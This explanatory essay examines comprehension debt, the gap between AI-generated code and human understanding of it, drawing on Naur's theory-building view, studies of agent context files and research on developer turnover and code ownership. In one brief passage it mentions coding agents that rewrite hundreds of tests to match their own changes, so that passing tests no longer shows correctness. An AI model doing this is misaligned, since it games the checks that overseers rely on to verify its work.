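# Comprehension debt in AI-written software and research codebases

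## What comprehension debt is and how it differs from technical debt

Comprehension debt is the gap between what people understand about a software system and what they need to understand to change it, debug it or answer for it. Programmers have always worked with such gaps. The term spread in 2025 and 2026, when AI tools began to write working code faster than the people responsible for it could learn how it worked. Many writers use "cognitive debt" for the same idea or a similar one.

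Much of the discussion goes back to one group of students. Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, taught an entrepreneurship course in which student teams built software products over a semester. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes how one team got stuck around week eight. Simple changes broke things in unexpected places, and the students blamed messy code and hurried shortcuts. Storey found that nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system should work together, and they had not written the reasons down. Storey allowed that the code might have been messy too, but judged the lost understanding to be the deeper problem.

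This is a teacher's anecdote about one team, with no comparison team. Storey does not say how much of the code AI had written, and students in a hurry could have had the same trouble without AI. In a short response to Storey, *How Generative and Agentic AI Shift Concern from Technical Debt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described a case in which AI's role is clear. Willison had prompted whole features into existence without reviewing how the AI had built them. This worked surprisingly well, but Willison began to get lost in the projects. Each new feature became harder to reason about, until Willison could no longer decide with confidence what to do next.

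### How teams write and check software

A repository stores a program's files and the history of every change to them. A commit is one saved step in that history. On most teams, a developer gathers one or more commits into a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the main version of the program. In code review, a colleague reads the proposal, asks questions about it, and approves it or sends it back. Review catches mistakes, and it also means that at least two people have looked at the code.

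Machines do some of the checking. Tests are small programs that run the main program on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Static analysis tools examine the source code without running it and flag suspicious patterns, such as a value that the program computes and never uses. Some of these tools also report cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a piece of code. Take three lines from a program that sells theater tickets:

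```
if age < 18:
    price = price / 2
print(price)
```

The program either halves the price or leaves it alone, so there are two paths and the complexity is 2. Another condition, such as a member discount, would raise it to 3. For simple code, the complexity is the number of decisions plus one. A high number is a sign that the code will be hard to follow and test, but it doesn't measure whether anyone on the team knows why under-18s pay half.

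Developers use AI in several forms. Autocompletion suggests the next words or lines as the developer types. A chat assistant answers questions and offers code, which the developer then places in the program. A coding agent carries out a whole task by searching the repository, editing files, running commands and tests, and correcting its own errors. Mahmoud (2026), in *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education*, describes a shift from completion and chat toward agents. This shift gives developers fewer occasions to look at the code. Someone who accepts a suggested line has at least seen it, and someone who pastes in a function has to work out where it goes, but a developer who hands a task to an agent can merge the result after reading only the agent's summary.

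### Where the idea came from

The debt metaphor predates AI coding tools. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, Ward Cunningham (1992), a programmer at Wyatt Software, compared shipping first-time code to going into debt. A little debt speeds up development if the team soon pays it back with a rewrite, and every minute spent on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest. Cunningham wrote that immature code might work fine and satisfy the customer, but too much of it would make the program "unmasterable". Each member of his small team had at least a general knowledge of the whole program, about four megabytes of source code, and he considered constant rewriting key to that understanding.

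In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor* (2009), Cunningham said the debt he had in mind arose because his team kept learning how best to think about its financial objects while the program still reflected its earlier thinking. The team removed the debt by reworking the program to match what it had learned. If a team only adds features and never does this rework, he said, the program eventually "does not contain any understanding" and all progress stops. He was correcting a misreading of the metaphor, and said he had never been in favor of writing code poorly.

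So understanding was part of technical debt from the beginning. Cunningham's programmers had come to understand more than their code reflected, and they fixed this by changing the code. AI-written code creates the opposite problem, because programmers have code they don't yet understand and can catch up only by learning how it works.

The term "technical debt" later came to refer to problems in the code itself. In *Technical Debt*, Fowler (2019), a widely read writer on software design, calls internal flaws that make a system harder to change "cruft" and treats the extra effort they cause as interest on the debt. This usage doesn't cover a lack of understanding, which left room for a separate term.

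Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center used the term "intellectual debt" in a 2019 essay, later reworked as a book chapter, to describe knowing that something works without knowing why. For example, chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but an explanation of how it works followed only in 1995. He argues that machine learning brings this "answers first, explanations later" pattern to many new fields, and that society as a whole takes on the debt. This debt is harder to clear than a software team's comprehension debt. Nobody could have looked up how aspirin worked in 1950, whereas a competent programmer with enough time can read AI-written code and work out what it does. The reasons behind the design may be harder to recover, because the code may not record them.

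In September 2025, the software trainer Jason Gorman applied the debt metaphor to AI-written code in *Comprehension Debt* (Gorman, 2025). He argues that the debt arises when teams produce code faster than they can understand it, and that only the scale of this is new. He says careful teams review and often rework what the AI produces, and frequently lose the time they had saved, while other teams check in code that nobody has read.

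Storey popularized the rival term "cognitive debt" in a February 2026 blog post, drawing on computer scientist Peter Naur's view that a program is above all a theory in its programmers' minds. The full paper followed in March and described three types of debt.

| Debt | Where it sits | What has gone wrong | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Code | Implementation choices make later changes harder | How the system can change |
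| Cognitive | People | Shared understanding erodes faster than the team renews it | How the team can reason about a change |
| Intent | Documents, tests and other records | Nobody has recorded the goals, constraints and reasons, or kept them current | Whether the system still matches its purpose, and how well people and AI agents can develop it |

Intent debt and cognitive debt don't always occur together. In a later post, Storey recalled unmarked intersections in rural Ireland, where locals knew who had the right of way and there were no problems until a stranger drove up. A small start-up can be in a similar position, with high intent debt but low cognitive debt, because everyone understands the goals but nothing is written down. The opposite also occurs, when a project has plenty of documentation but the people working on it still don't understand it.

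Also in March 2026, the software engineer Addy Osmani retold Storey's story of the student team in *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026), using Gorman's term and treating the two names as equivalent. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 sources, mostly blog posts and articles by people who work in software, and found more from that month than from any other. Some of these writers preferred other labels, such as "verification debt" for approving changes one has not fully read.

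### Which gap, and whose

These authors define the debt in different ways. Osmani defines it as the gap between how much code exists and how much of it any human being genuinely understands. By that measure, nearly every project has always had a large debt, because developers build on libraries they have never read, usually without harm. Storey, in a follow-up post, compared a system's evolving structure with the team's shared understanding of how and why it works. This is closer to what a team has to know, but it still doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. Other definitions concern the time or effort needed later. Gorman, in *Super-Mediocrity* and neighboring posts, counts the extra time a team needs to build understanding once the AI tool cannot do the job. Mahmoud, building on a study of student diaries, similarly describes the debt as deferred learning and maintenance effort.

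Tavantzis and colleagues offer the most useful definition of comprehension debt, as the accumulated gap between the understanding available to an individual or team and the understanding their current or future work requires. Ignorance therefore counts as debt only if somebody will need the knowledge. The definition includes neither the consequences of the gap nor the use of AI. *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026), by contrast, reserves "cognitive debt" for the lack of understanding that arises when generative AI takes over much of the thinking. Under the broader definition, a new employee who has to work on a colleague's ten-year-old program also has comprehension debt, and whether AI makes the gap grow faster is an empirical question.

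Both individuals and teams can have comprehension debt, and a person's debt can differ from the team's. Storey insists that the debt belongs to the team, since no one has ever needed to understand a whole system as long as the group together understood enough of it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) defines an individual version as a person's insufficient comprehension of a system for a specific task. Suppose only one of five developers knows how the payment code works. The team has no debt for planned work on that code, since the others can ask. But if payments fail at night while a different developer is on call, that developer has a large debt, and if the expert resigns, the whole team has one.

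The older, psychological sense of "cognitive debt" is best kept separate from comprehension debt. As Oertel and colleagues recount, it came from a study that recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays and found the weakest neural connectivity among those who used ChatGPT. That finding concerns mental engagement, and a fully engaged programmer can still know nothing about the system they are working on.

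### What the borrower owes

Fowler illustrates technical debt with a feature that would take four days to add to well-organized code but takes six in the team's tangled code. The two extra days are interest, and the five days it would take to untangle the code are the principal. Cleaning up first takes longer if the team is adding only one such feature (nine days instead of six), but it saves time if the team is adding three (17 days instead of 18).

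Comprehension debt fits the same scheme. The principal is the work of learning the parts of the system that the team will need to know. The interest is the extra time each change or repair takes until the team learns them, plus the damage from changes made without understanding them. One practitioner quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues contrasted a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when no one does. These figures illustrate the extra time but are not measurements.

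In practice, comprehension debt and technical debt differ most in how a team can reduce them. A team can reduce technical debt by having an agent reorganize the code overnight, but nobody learns anything from that, and whoever knew the old structure now has to learn the new one. Storey expects AI to reduce technical debt while increasing the other two kinds. To reduce cognitive debt, she recommends sessions in which developers explain code they did not write, and reviews after something breaks. She even suggests having an agent build a feature again in a different way, now that generating code takes little effort, so that the team can rebuild its understanding.

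The principal can also grow while a team waits. Someone who made a decision yesterday can quickly explain it, but a year later that person may have left. If an agent made the decision in a session that no one saved, perhaps no one ever knew the reason. Storey warns that recovering intent later is difficult and sometimes impossible.

Another difference, according to Osmani, is that teams usually take on technical debt knowingly and know roughly where it lies, while comprehension debt builds up over hundreds of reviews in which the code looked fine and the next pull request was waiting. This is generally true, but it does not strictly separate the two. Storey points out that teams also take on technical debt by accident, and that her students made a sensible choice in putting quick feedback on their ideas ahead of careful engineering. The person who accepts the code may also not be the one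 who later has to understand it. A developer who merges an unread change gets credit for speed, and a colleague may spend a day months later working out what it does.

Clean code that passes all its tests can still carry comprehension debt, because tests and analysis tools don't measure how well people understand the program. Suppose two companies have identical copies of a repository, which one company's staff wrote over five years and the other company bought yesterday. They have the same technical debt, but the buyer has far more comprehension debt. Tests reduce the buyer's risk, but only for behavior that somebody thought to specify. Osmani gives the example of an item that turns completely transparent when the user drags it, which nobody writes a test for because nobody thinks it might happen. And if an agent changes the program and then updates hundreds of tests to match, passing those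 tests no longer shows whether the new behavior is right.

Some developers doubt that cognitive debt needs its own name. Michael Würsch, commenting on Storey's first post, argued that it is a failure of ordinary engineering discipline, which clear specifications, rigorous review and good documentation should prevent. Storey agreed in principle but replied that the incentives had changed, because when structure is so easy to produce, even a disciplined team has to deliberately hold back. Storey thus conceded that the remedies are old. The name is still useful for diagnosis, since a team that mistakes missing knowledge for messy code, as Storey's students did at first, will spend its time fixing the wrong problem.

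Comprehension debt and technical debt can't always be told apart, because people who do not understand a system make poor changes to it, and poor code is harder to understand. *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* hypothesizes that generative AI could speed up this kind of spiral in scientific software. The student team may have had both problems, and an interview in week eight could not establish which came first.

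### Where the comparison with a loan fails

Comprehension debt has no agreed unit, and Fowler considers even the costs of technical debt impossible to measure objectively. The practitioners whom Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed suggest tracking how long a team takes to recover from failures, or how often its changes go wrong, but both figures depend on many things besides understanding. Others suggest picking files that change often and testing whether two engineers can explain each one. Gorman proposes roughly gauging how comprehensible a piece of code is by showing it to ten developers and asking what it will do in a given case. If eight predict correctly, the code scores 80% for that group. This measures understanding more directly, but it covers only single pieces of code and leaves out the reasons for the design.

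Unlike interest on money, which accrues with time, interest on technical debt is due only when someone has to work on the code, as Fowler notes. An ugly module that nobody needs to change can therefore stay as it is. The same is true of comprehension debt. If a script converts one batch of files and is then deleted, the debt is cancelled, and its owner's poor understanding of it causes no further work. But it is hard to know in advance which code will stay untouched. A module that has run without trouble for three years becomes urgent when someone finds a security hole in it or a customer asks why it refused a payment.

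A borrower also normally knows that a loan exists, but a team may wrongly believe it understands a system until a change goes wrong. Unlike a repaid loan, comprehension debt can return, because people forget what they once understood.

### A year of borrowing, with invented numbers

An example with invented figures shows how these pieces interact. A team starting a new program can learn 2,000 lines of code a week well enough to change them safely, and each week it forgets 1% of what it knew. While the team writes by hand, it adds 1,000 lines a week. After a year the program has 52,000 lines and the team forgets about 500 of them a week, but it has ample time to relearn those, so there is no gap between the code it has and the code it understands.

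Now the team adopts coding agents and adds 5,000 lines a week, with the same capacity to learn. If U is the number of lines it understands, then each week

U(next week) = 0.99 × U(this week) + 2,000.

Starting from zero, U reaches about 81,400 after 52 weeks. The program has 260,000 lines by then, so nobody understands about 178,600 of them. Forgetting accounts for some 22,600 of those lines, and the rest are there because the team produces code faster than it learns it. Forgetting also means the team could never understand more than 200,000 lines, because at that level it would forget 2,000 lines a week, as many as it can learn.

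The 178,600 lines are the gap as Osmani defines it. Under the working definition, the debt depends on what work the team will have to do. Suppose next year's changes and repairs involve 100,000 of the 260,000 lines. If everything the team has learned is in that part, it is short by 18,600 lines. If its knowledge is spread evenly across the program, it knows roughly 31,300 of the lines it needs and is short by 68,700, which would take about 34 weeks to learn even if the team forgot nothing and added no new code. If it studied only the wrong parts, it is short by all 100,000. A team with agents might therefore gain more from choosing carefully what to learn than from learning somewhat faster.

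Lines are a crude measure of understanding, and the model leaves out the problem Storey's students had. A team could know every function in a program and still be unable to explain how the parts fit together or why anyone built them that way.

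## Programming as theory building, and what is lost when AI writes the code

Storey's students had lost their knowledge of how the parts of their program fit together and why. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Peter Naur (1985) called this knowledge the program's theory. He argued that it is the main product of programming, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. Storey and others cite the essay for this general idea, but Naur went further and argued that nobody could write the theory down. If he was right, better documentation cannot fully make up for nobody having learned how an AI-written program works.

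### What Naur meant by a theory

Naur took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing facts about it. A person who fishes well or tells good jokes shows this ability partly by noticing and correcting mistakes. The ability can't consist of following rules, because people can follow rules well or badly, so they would need further rules for following the first ones, and so on without end. Someone has a theory in Ryle's sense if they can do the thing well and can also explain it, answer questions about it and argue about it.

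Naur's example is Newton's mechanics. A person who has the theory knows that force equals mass times acceleration, but must also see how the law applies to pendulums and planets and recognize other situations of the same kind. Naur held that nobody can state the criteria for such similarities, just as nobody can for the similarity of two faces, tunes or wines. His argument depends on this claim, because if programmers rely on similarities that no set of rules captures, no document can contain everything they know.

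According to Naur, a programmer who has a program's theory can do three things. First, she can explain how the code and the world correspond. In the program that halves the price of theater tickets for under-18s, she knows which line deals with children's prices, and she knows that the program ignores school groups because the box office handles them by phone. Second, she can justify each part of the program, such as why the limit is 18 and not 16. Third, she can respond well when the theater asks for a change. If it decides to offer half price to people who accompany disabled visitors, she can judge whether this is one more case of the existing discount or needs its own place in the program.

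There are usually many ways to make such a change, and all of them may produce the right price. Some extend the design naturally, and others are patches. Naur thought that only someone with the theory can tell these apart, and that a program decays when people without it make the changes. Tests don't show whether a change fits the design, because they check only the price.

### A compiler with good documentation

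Naur's main evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. One group had written a compiler that worked very well. A second group wanted to build one for a slightly larger version of the same language, on a different computer, and decided to start from the first group's work. It received the full annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the original programmers.

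The second group worked out how to add the new language features and sent its proposals to the first group for review. In several major cases the proposals ignored facilities that the existing structure already provided and the documentation discussed at length, and instead used patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. The first group spotted the problems at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Years later, other programmers took over the second group's compiler without any help from the first group. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but the many shapeless additions around it had made it ineffective.

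Naur's other case concerns a program of about 200,000 lines that monitored factory production. The programmers who found faults for its producer had worked on it full time for several years, since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code, and could not think of any other documentation that would help them. The programmers who ran the system at particular sites had documentation and guidance, but they regularly had problems because they had not properly understood the documentation. The producer's programmers solved these problems easily.

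Both stories come from Naur's own experience or from people with first-hand knowledge, and he gives no names or counts. The first group was judging its own design against other people's alternatives, and the second might have reached the same insight with a few more months of study. The stories make it plausible that excellent documentation can leave out something a competent team needs, but they don't establish that no documentation could supply it.

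### Life, death and revival

In Naur's terms, a program is alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes to it. It dies when that team breaks up, though it may keep running and producing useful results. The death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. New programmers can keep a program alive, but they have to work closely with people who already have the theory, much as a music student learns an instrument under a teacher. They can't get the theory from the code and documentation alone.

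To revive a dead program, a new team would have to rebuild its theory. Naur called doing this from the documentation alone "strictly impossible", but he also wrote that revival is at best costly and may produce a theory that differs from the original. These statements are consistent only if the original theory cannot be recovered and the costly work is building a new one to fit the old code. He advised discarding the code and letting the new team solve the problem afresh, which he expected to cost no more than revival and possibly less.

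This seems too strong. Programmers routinely fix systems whose authors retired long ago, and volunteers send working changes to open-source projects run by people they have never met. In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke agrees with most of Naur's essay but thinks Naur overstated this point, at least for large programs. Rewriting a large program from scratch also throws away years of fixes for problems the new team hasn't yet encountered.

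Naur's partial defense is that he expected wholly dead programs to be rare, because an organization would hardly hand one to people who knew nothing of the original team's theory. Open-source volunteers also have help, since a project's maintainers can reject a change that doesn't fit, as the first compiler group did. But this doesn't cover the retired authors, and Naur's own compiler is evidence against his claim. Programmers who had no contact with the first group kept that compiler going for years. They lost the benefit of its design, which was a serious loss but didn't make their work impossible. A more defensible claim is that strangers can slowly form a working theory from the code, but that it will lack any reasons they can't infer or look up. Comprehension debt could then be reduced later, with more effort and not always in full.

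### When an agent writes the code

A programmer who adds the new theater discount by hand has to find the right place for it, choose between several ways of writing it, and see what goes wrong. *The Substrate Collapse* (Brett Wheeler, 2026) argues that writing any substantial piece of code usually forced its author to build a theory of it, at least while the work lasted. The link was imperfect because people pasted in snippets they did not understand and forgot code they had once understood. But when an agent writes the code and a person merges it, nothing forces anyone to form a theory.

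Memory probably matters too. People tend to remember material better when they have produced it than when they have only read it, which psychologists call the "generation effect". In a typical experiment, some participants read a pair such as "hot, cold", while others see "hot, c___" and supply the second word. Those who supply the word tend to remember it better. Programs are very different from word pairs, and remembering code is not the same as understanding it, so only experiments that compare self-written with generated code can show how far the effect applies to programming. Another reason to expect a difference is that people who write a program usually try a few designs that fail, so they know why the final version isn't the obvious one, while readers see only the final version.

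Still, people can form a theory of code they didn't write. Goedecke usually has two or three agents working at once and compares their results with a mental picture of the whole system. Goedecke roughly estimates that 80% of the results don't fit that picture and get a quick correction or none. The other 20% get a careful review, and about half of those become pull requests. Like the second compiler group, the agents propose changes, and Goedecke, like the first, has the theory needed to notice which ones would damage the design.

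Goedecke concedes that his picture of a program is less detailed than when he wrote every line, but argues that every programmer's picture leaves things out. Few web developers, for example, know exactly how the operating system handles a network connection. The comparison is only partly fair, because an operating system has maintainers who understand it. If a team hasn't understood part of its own program, there may be nobody to ask. Goedecke also learned to build such pictures before agents existed. It is an open question whether a developer who has only directed agents could form one good enough to reject most of the agents' work.

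At the other extreme, a developer merges the agent's work without forming any theory of the program. By Naur's definition, such a program is dead on its first day, even if it runs perfectly. You can't tell this from the repository because, as Wheeler notes, the history of changes looks the same whether the person who merged the code understood all of it or none. Developers can also gradually end up without a theory while still instructing the agent, as Willison did. Asking for features teaches them what the program should do, but they have to examine the agent's work to learn how the program does it.

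### A theory that lasts one session

A third possibility is that the agent forms something like a theory and the people don't. Goedecke points out that an agent's logs are full of guesses about how a system works, attempts to confirm or refute them, and revised guesses. He often races agents to find the cause of a fault, and the agents sometimes win.

*Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) measured how well models build up a picture of a program in this way. Each model explored three artificially generated Python programs of 27 to 30 modules. It had 20 actions, such as opening a file, and had to list the dependencies between modules after every three. The score combined the share of reported links that were real with the share of real links that the model reported, and a perfect map scored 1. GPT-5.3-Codex reached 0.68 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.66, against 0.58 for the best simple search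 procedure. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a partial map by the ninth step and then dropped 12 correct links in a single update. Keeping its earlier maps helped GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored only 0.54 without interim maps, but made no real difference to this score for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study was a small pilot with one run per program, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. A dependency map is also only part of what Naur meant by a theory.

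An agent normally keeps what it works out only until the session ends. The trade publication VentureBeat quoted Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, as writing that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". *Long-running Agents* repeats the company's comparison to a project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive knowing nothing about the previous shift. Naur's new programmers could spend months beside people who had the theory, whereas an agent gets whatever text the team has prepared and has to start again in the next session.

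Developers try to fill this gap with notes. *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 sessions, found that developers had AI write plans and progress notes mainly for later AI use, including to carry work from one session to the next. Many projects also keep context files, which an agent loads at the start of every session. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked such files in 3,346 open-source projects and estimated that only 2.2% of the statements about file and folder locations were wrong. Rules about which parts of a program may use which others were much less reliable. Of 184 such rules, 33 were untrue when written, usually because existing code already broke them. These rules often described the design the team wanted rather than the one it had, and a reader who lacks the theory can't easily tell whether to trust the rule or the code.

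*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026), a census of 22,854 popular repositories, found that 26.3% had context files for coding agents and that 74% of the instructions in those files gave no reason. AI models did most of the classifying, so the second figure is approximate. An agent given only the instruction "do not import this library" will probably obey, but it can't tell when the rule no longer makes sense.

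It is also unclear whether these files make agents more successful. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, gave four agents 438 programming tasks, with and without context files. The files had no significant effect on how many tasks the agents completed, and they raised costs by more than 20% on average. The agents followed specific instructions well, but general overviews of the repository didn't help. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also detected no gain in correctness in three Python repositories. These results are weak evidence for Naur's view, because an agent can find most of what an overview contains by reading the code, so the overviews may have been redundant. The larger study also used tests to decide whether a task was solved, and the second compiler group's patches might well have passed such tests.

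Saved conversations could preserve more of the reasons. *Tracybot* (2026) observes that developers make many design decisions while talking to an agent and then commit only the code. The tool links each piece of generated code to the prompts behind it. Some projects store whole transcripts in the repository, and *SWE-chat* (2026) gets its data from these. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes a shorter record for an agent that maintains research files. The agent writes a few lines about its decisions and reasons at each session boundary, because rereading the files alone would show what they contain but not why it arranged them that way.

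Such records might have helped Storey's students, who could not explain some of their own design decisions. Naur would answer that a record covers only the questions that came up at the time, while a person with the theory can deal with new ones. The second compiler group had long written discussions of the design and still missed how the design applied to their problem. A transcript has one advantage over ordinary documentation because it can include the options people considered and rejected. But somebody has to find the relevant passage among thousands of pages, and already having some of the theory helps them know what to look for.

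*Holding A Theory* recalls a hopeful misreading of Naur, in which the program's structure bears out the theory behind it. In *Knowledge as Code*, Martin Monperrus (2026) defends something close to this and openly claims the opposite of Naur. Agents retain nothing between sessions, so the theory has to be kept outside them, and Monperrus argues that code is the main place for it because people can inspect code and machines can run and test it. One of his examples is a simplified program for calculating patients' radiation doses. A test compares the calculated dose with a detector reading and fails if the treatment machine drifts over time, whereas a written manual would have gone out of date.

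This is an advantage over documents, but it doesn't cover everything a theory does. Monperrus admits that a computer cannot execute goals, values or the reasons for a choice, and that these have to go into comments, which no test checks. The test in his own example accepts an error of less than 2%, but the program doesn't record why 2% is the right limit. Someone deciding whether to relax the limit for a new machine needs Naur's second ability, and won't find it in the code. In Monperrus's *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026), a generated agent rebuilt itself from a 926-word specification. The paper treats the specification, instead of the code, as the lasting product, but a specification can leave out reasons just as easily.

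### Can a language model hold the theory?

*A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) takes Naur to imply that a model cannot learn a program's theory, so the programmer must do all the work of building and retaining it. Naur did describe the theory as bound to human beings, but his reasons are less decisive now than they were in 1985.

Ryle's test is about what someone can do, so an agent passes a good part of it if it traces a fault through a large program, explains the cause and correctly answers questions about it. Goedecke doesn't much care whether the theory behind these abilities is real or a synthetic equivalent. In his argument about similarity, Naur held that rules could not capture a theory because nobody can state the criteria by which people recognize faces or tunes. This seemed to exclude computers at the time, because they mostly followed rules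 that people had written. Neural networks have since learned to recognize faces and tunes from examples, without anyone stating the criteria. Naur's argument still counts against putting the whole theory in a document, but it doesn't obviously rule out a model that acquires one.

The best argument against an agent having a theory of a program is that it knows too little about the world outside the program. Naur wrote that only someone who understands the whole world can decide which parts of it matter to a program. An agent has only the repository, whatever it can look up, and what people type. If the theater's manager promised a local school last week that its teachers could come in free, the agent won't account for this until somebody mentions it, whereas a programmer who works in the building may well have heard. Skeptics add that models learn from texts that other people produced while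 building theories, and Naur thought that reading such texts was not enough even for humans. This second objection is stronger against a chat assistant than against an agent, which can change a program, run it and see what breaks.

Tests of what models know about code support both sides. *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) found that models did consistently well on questions about where something is in a repository, and much less well on questions about design rationale and trade-offs. This is roughly the difference between having a map of the program and having Naur's second ability. The best model in that test was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may have narrowed the gap. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) describes a model's tendency to guess what functions do from their names. In another case, an agent carefully traced five functions but missed later code that already handled the problem it had found,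 and gave a confident wrong answer. Human programmers make the same mistakes, but someone who had worked on the program for years would be less likely to miss that code.

An agent seems able to hold part of a program's theory for the length of a session, and often enough of it to make a good change. But if a developer later opens a new session and asks why the discount rule is where it is, the agent doesn't remember the decision and must work out an answer from the code and any notes. The answer may be right, but it's easy to find a sensible explanation for a choice that somebody made for a different reason, or for none. A developer without a theory of the program has little to check that explanation against.

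## What research on staff turnover and code ownership can say about AI authorship

Long before coding agents, software teams had to work on code whose author was gone. Programmers resign, move to other projects and forget what they wrote, and researchers have measured how often this happens and what follows. Their results are a rough model for agent-written code, whose author is also not around to ask. The same research produced the usual methods of using version history to estimate who knows a program. Those methods depend on people understanding the code they commit, which is less certain when an agent wrote it.

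### When the author leaves

Rigby and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, studied a project at the telecommunications company Avaya and Google's Chrome browser. They called a file abandoned once version control records showed that people who had left the project were the last to change at least 90% of its lines. In an average quarter, 209 files in the Avaya project became abandoned. Using a method that banks apply to rare financial losses, the researchers estimated that 642 or more would become abandoned in one quarter out of 20.

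That estimate comes from only eight quarters of data, but the pattern held in other projects. Nassif and Robillard (2017), in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, repeated the analysis on eight open-source projects, including Linux. Losses were small in most quarters and very large in a few. In the worst 5% of quarters, the average loss was between 2 and 11 times the project's overall mean. In seven of the eight projects, at least a quarter of the abandoned files were still in the program two years later and no active developer had taken them over.

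Developers who took over abandoned files usually had experience on the project. In a review of the Avaya and Chrome study, Wilson (2021) quotes its finding that 81% of the developers who took over files at Avaya had at least a year's experience on the project, against 54% at Chrome. These developers knew the surrounding program, even though they had not written the file. The damage from a departure therefore depends on who is left. Nassif and Robillard also cite a study in which people joining and leaving a project was associated with lower software quality, while moves within the project showed no significant link, possibly because a colleague who has moved to another team still answers questions.

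### When the author stays but forgets

In *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues (2018) asked 60 open-source developers to name a file they had worked on and rate from memory how well they knew it, then compared the ratings with the version history. Developers gave higher ratings to files they had changed on more days (rank correlation 0.67) and to files in which they had written more of the current lines (0.55).

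To estimate how fast this knowledge fades, the researchers used a forgetting curve from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus:

R = e^(−t/s)

Here R is the share a person still remembers after t days, and s is the strength of the memory. Among the 27 developers who had committed to their file only once, the median strength was 65. At that strength, a developer forgets half of what they knew in 45 days and three quarters in 90. The curve did not fit developers who kept returning to a file, because each return refreshed their memory.

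All of these figures come from self-ratings, which may be too generous. In *What developers (care to) recall*, Krüger and Hebig interviewed developers about their own systems, and the developers lowered their self-assessments as they thought the systems through. The developers considered the architecture and the intent behind the code most important to remember, and their recall of something was related to how important they found it. So a developer who has forgotten half of a file may still know what it is for.

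The 60 surveyed developers also rated how closely they followed other people's changes to their files, and this had almost no correlation (0.04) with how well they knew the file. This result is more directly relevant to agents, because supervising one consists largely of following changes that somebody else made. But Krüger and colleagues suspected that some respondents counted reading notifications as following changes, so the result may show only that skimming teaches people little. Hajari, Malmir and colleagues (2023) expect more from proper review. In *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation*, they propose choosing reviewers partly to spread knowledge of the code, so that a developer's departure does less harm.

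### Ownership and defects

If it matters who knows the code, programs with a clear main author should have fewer faults. Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2011), in *Don't Touch My Code!*, tested this on Windows Vista and Windows 7. For each component, they measured the share of changes made by the top contributor and counted the minor contributors, who each made less than 5% of the changes (Software Archeology @ RIT, *Week 8 Status*, 2015). Both measures were related to faults before release and failures afterwards, and components with a strong owner had fewer of both.

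The result does not hold equally in every project. Gall, Devanbu and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality*, had already compared Vista with the Eclipse programming tool and the Firefox browser, and found that the strength of the effect varied with how each project was run. Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, in *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*, looked for the same relationship in seven open-source Java projects and could not confirm that it holds generally. A later study, which the research company DX summarized, again found more defects in files with more contributors. These studies do not show that shared ownership causes defects, since a file that much of a program depends on attracts many contributors and many bug reports for that reason alone.

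These studies are hard to apply to agent-written code because they do not separate an owner's knowledge of a component from their sense of responsibility for it. Owners usually have both. Someone who has an agent write a whole component and merges it alone has made 100% of the changes on record. This person may well feel responsible for the component, and will get the call when it fails, but may not know how it works.

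### Estimating who knows the code

A team can estimate how exposed it is to departures by calculating its truck factor, the smallest number of people whose loss would leave most of the program without anyone who knows it. The usual calculation starts with a formula that estimates how well each developer knows each file.

The formula goes back to Fritz, Ou and Murphy (2009), in *Degree-of-Knowledge*. They asked seven professional developers to rate how well they knew randomly chosen pieces of code, from 1 (no knowledge) to 5 (able to reproduce it without looking). They collected 246 ratings and looked for the combination of factors that best predicted them. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, applied the part about authorship to whole files:

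DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

DOA stands for degree of authorship. FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, DL is the number of changes the developer made to it, and AC is the number of changes other people made. Creating a file counts as much as nearly seven later changes.

In the theater's ticket program, Ana created the file with the price rules and has changed it five more times, and Ben has changed it twice. Ana's score is 3.293 + 1.098 + 0.820 − 0.353, or about 4.86, and Ben's is about 3.0. The method divides each score by the highest score for that file. It counts someone as an author if the result is above 0.75 and the original score is at least 3.293. Ben's result is 0.62, so the method counts Ana as the file's only author.

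The algorithm then removes the developer who is an author of the most files and checks how many files still have an author. It repeats this until fewer than half of the files have one. The truck factor is the number of developers it has removed.

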